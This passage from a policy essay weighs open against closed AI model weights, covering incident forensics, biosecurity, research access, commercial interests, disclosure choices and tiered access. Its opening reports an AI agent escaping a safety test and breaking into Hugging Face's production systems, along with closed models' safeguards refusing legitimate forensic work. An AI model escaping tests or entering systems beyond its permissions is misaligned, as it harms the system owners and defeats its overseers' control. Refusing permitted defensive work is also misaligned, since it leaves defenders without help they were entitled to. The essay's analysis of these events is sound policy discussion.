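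The main example for supporters of openness is a July 2026 incident in which an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from a safety test and got into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Nvidia's account, reported by Shivam in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, closed AI services blocked parts of the forensic work because they could not distinguish the investigators from the attackers. Hugging Face then reportedly ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and help contain the intrusion. CBS News also reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged the work as an attempted exploit.

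This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse. GLM-5.2 was months behind the leading closed models, so refusals, rather than a lack of capability, had held the investigators back. A closed developer could have solved the problem by approving Hugging Face's security staff in advance, but advance approval does not help a victim who first applies during a break-in. Some victims also can't send evidence to an outside company. NTIA lists the ability to use sensitive data without sharing it among the security benefits of open models.

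It is unclear how much longer the investigation would have taken without GLM-5.2. The account of the refusals also comes partly from Nvidia, which was using the incident to promote a new security alliance. The intruder was built on closed models. This supports the letter's claim that closed models can fail, but not the claim that open ones are safer.

Amodei's main counterexample is biology. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compares this defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The first US authorisation came about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and producing and distributing enough doses took much longer. Even if every vaccine laboratory had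 the same model, vaccines would still need trials, factories and people to give the injections.

The reply to Amodei is that the attack may be slower than he fears, because making a virus also requires skill and equipment. Özcan and colleagues compare two expert reports on biological misuse. The National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised design tools and was less alarmed than RAND, which warned that general language models were rapidly approaching expert performance. Both agreed that an attacker would still need substantial scientific expertise.

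The letter discusses defence almost entirely in terms of cybersecurity, where a repair can spread quickly. Amodei's example is from a field where protection has to reach people physically. Both could be right about their own example. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions, but a test can only measure how much a model helps an attacker. Governments need to look at hospitals, vaccine factories and past epidemics to estimate how long the defence would take.

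### Outside research and the concentration of power

Researchers need weights for work they cannot do through a hosted service, such as examining a model's internal calculations, changing the model to see what happens, or repeating an experiment after the company has retired the version they used. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights make such research possible and expose models to more people, who may notice problems the developer missed. Wei and colleagues' test of Evo 2, for example, required retraining the model and inspecting its internal activity.

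But weights alone don't make a model open to scrutiny. Without the training data, researchers often can't tell whether a model learned a bias from that data or whether the data included the answers to a test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that some major developers of open models don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Selected researchers could also study unreleased weights on a company's premises, though the company would then choose who examines its model.

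The letter also argues that if a few companies control the most capable models, they control the prices and conditions of use, and a failure at one of them affects all its customers. A business that keeps its own copy of a model avoids some of this dependence. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, its customers abroad could do nothing about it, whereas a company running downloaded weights could have carried on.

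Gomes extends the argument to countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries have regions with the specialised chips that AI uses. China and the United States together have 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world has 52. Most governments therefore cannot train a leading model, but many could download a smaller one and adapt it to their languages and laws. If other countries restrict those downloads, these governments must send their data to a foreign service or do without.

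Open weights reduce this dependence but don't remove it. A country that downloads a model still has to buy chips and rely on a foreign developer for the next version. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will reduce concentration among chip makers and computing providers. There may also be fewer independent models than products, because thousands of products adapted from the same open model can share its faults.

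Amodei worries mainly about a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds the most powerful models and uses them for military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such models have open weights, since a government could train the most dangerous one in secret. He therefore proposes restricting chips, and someone who accepts that proposal could still support publishing most weights.

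### Commercial interests on both sides

Critics of restriction argue that closed developers profit from secrecy they justify on safety grounds. A company that keeps its weights private can charge for every use, and outsiders often can't check its reasons, so they have grounds to doubt its warnings. When some people accused Anthropic of this in July, Amodei answered that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He said a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and that such protection had never been his goal.

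His opposition to a ban counts in his favour, because a ban would have hurt Anthropic's cheapest competitors. But the measures he supports would hurt them too. Chinese developers would find it harder to train strong models without American chips or answers from Claude. Mandatory tests would apply equally to open and closed models but would probably matter more to open developers, who cannot correct a failure after release.

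The letter's signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that can run open models. Many of the smaller signatories build products on other companies' models and benefit when those models are cheap. Özcan and colleagues note that a developer may publish weights to lower the price of the kind of product a competitor sells and increase demand for its own other products. The academic debate is not entirely separate from these interests, since staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face co-wrote the marginal-risk test with university researchers.

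Signing a letter also commits a company to little. Shivam reports that Google and OpenAI supported the letter but did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members pledged to share security research, code and models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban.

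Because of these interests, a company's unsupported statement about danger or safety deserves less weight than a test that a disinterested group can repeat, though the interests do not show that any claim is false. By that standard, the July tests of Kimi K3 by two government institutes are more useful than either the letter or Amodei's reply, although those institutes belong to governments with industries to protect.

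### Disclosing what a model can do

A developer that withholds a model still has to decide what to say about it. Suppose a company discovers that its model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in making a pathogen. If the company announces this, health officials can prepare and legislators can act, but would-be attackers also learn that the step is achievable and that a similar model may be worth trying.

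| Method | What defenders and the public learn | What an attacker learns | Who can check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The danger and how it works | The same | Anyone with the skill and equipment |
| Summary | That the danger exists | That it is worth trying | Nobody outside the company |
| Delayed detail | A summary now, the rest later | The details, after a repair if all goes well | Anyone, but only later |
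| Disclosure to an official body | What the body decides to tell them | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | The body's own experts |

Full publication makes sense when defenders can act on the details faster than attackers can, or when attackers already know them. It is hard to justify for an untreatable pathogen. A summary reveals much less, but a capable attacker may be able to fill in the rest, and everyone else has to trust the company.

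Delaying the release of details works best when a particular event will end the danger. A company can wait for a software patch, and the scientists who withheld the botulinum sequence were waiting for evidence of an effective antitoxin. If no remedy is likely, the company has no obvious date for publishing the withheld details, and the delay can become permanent.

An official body can check a finding without revealing it to the public or to attackers. Özcan and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes work with national security agencies and turn sensitive findings into guidance that reveals no critical weaknesses. Their model is the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses new chemistry that could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention. But an official body can also overreact, and if it keeps its reasoning secret,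 as the US government did with the order against Fable 5, outsiders may be unable to tell.

A company could combine these methods by giving the full evidence to an official body immediately, publishing a summary that the body has confirmed, and releasing the details once the problem is fixed. If the public trusts the body, its confirmation would give people a reason to believe the summary without revealing how to repeat the experiment.

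The case for publishing at least a summary is stronger when open models are close behind. NTIA treats the abilities of leading closed models as an early warning, because open models are likely to match them within months or years. Given the lags measured in 2026, a company that announces a new hacking ability may give defenders about half a year's notice. If it says nothing, defenders may first learn of the ability when anyone can download a model that has it. The announcement may also encourage rivals to catch up sooner, but selling a capable model has much the same effect.

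### Positions between open and closed

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access:

- AI for learning would have deliberately limited abilities and could have open weights.
- AI for exploration would serve researchers and businesses, with identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises.
- Frontier AI would be available only to vetted organisations, and nobody could download it publicly.

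A system would go into the highest tier indicated by any of four criteria: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious a failure in its field would be, and its intended use and safety record. A fairly weak agent that could acquire resources or start other agents might therefore belong in the frontier tier. Toh and Jain want independent bodies to define the tiers, so that developers are not the only judges of their own models.

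Models like Kimi K3 are a problem for this plan. K3 was near the frontier when it came out, and thousands of people may already have the weights. A regulator could stop companies in its own country from publishing such models, but that would not affect existing copies or foreign developers. Amodei objects to a ban on similar grounds.

Özcan and colleagues propose tying a model's openness to its demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it, much as they apply for genetic data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets people work with a model without receiving its weights. One recipient of an approved download can make the file public, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed. A sandbox avoids this risk but limits what researchers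 can change.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would reserve the most intensive testing, with outside audits and continued monitoring, for open models that surpass the best closed ones. This is consistent with judging a release by its marginal risk, and it would spare small developers most of the cost. But a model can lead in biology without leading overall, so evaluators would need to compare models separately on each dangerous ability.

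Gomes proposes letting weights circulate and putting the controls in hardware, with chips that verify what they are running. This could preserve access for poorer countries while making large-scale misuse easier to detect. But it would do little about the many older chips that lack such features, and Barnett and colleagues gave a related technology a low readiness rating.

A simpler compromise is to publish older models on a schedule. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5. Musk called it the company's best model of the previous year and said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. The developer earns money from a model while it is new, and researchers eventually get a permanent copy. This would also help with the problem Kapoor and colleagues describe, that companies retire models scientists need to repeat their experiments.

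If open models usually catch up in four months, a closed model that becomes public after a year would have had open equivalents for about eight months, so its release should add little general capability. It could still add a specialised ability that no open model has matched. NTIA also warns that attackers can use open weights to develop methods that work on closed models with similar properties. An old model may be especially useful for this if its developer still sells a closely related one.

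Instead of using a fixed date, a developer could publish an old model only after somebody else's open model had matched it on every dangerous ability. That would keep the marginal risk low, but the least cautious developer would then decide when all the others published. Fixed limits on hacking and biological ability would avoid this, but they would keep some old models closed long after equally dangerous ones had become public.
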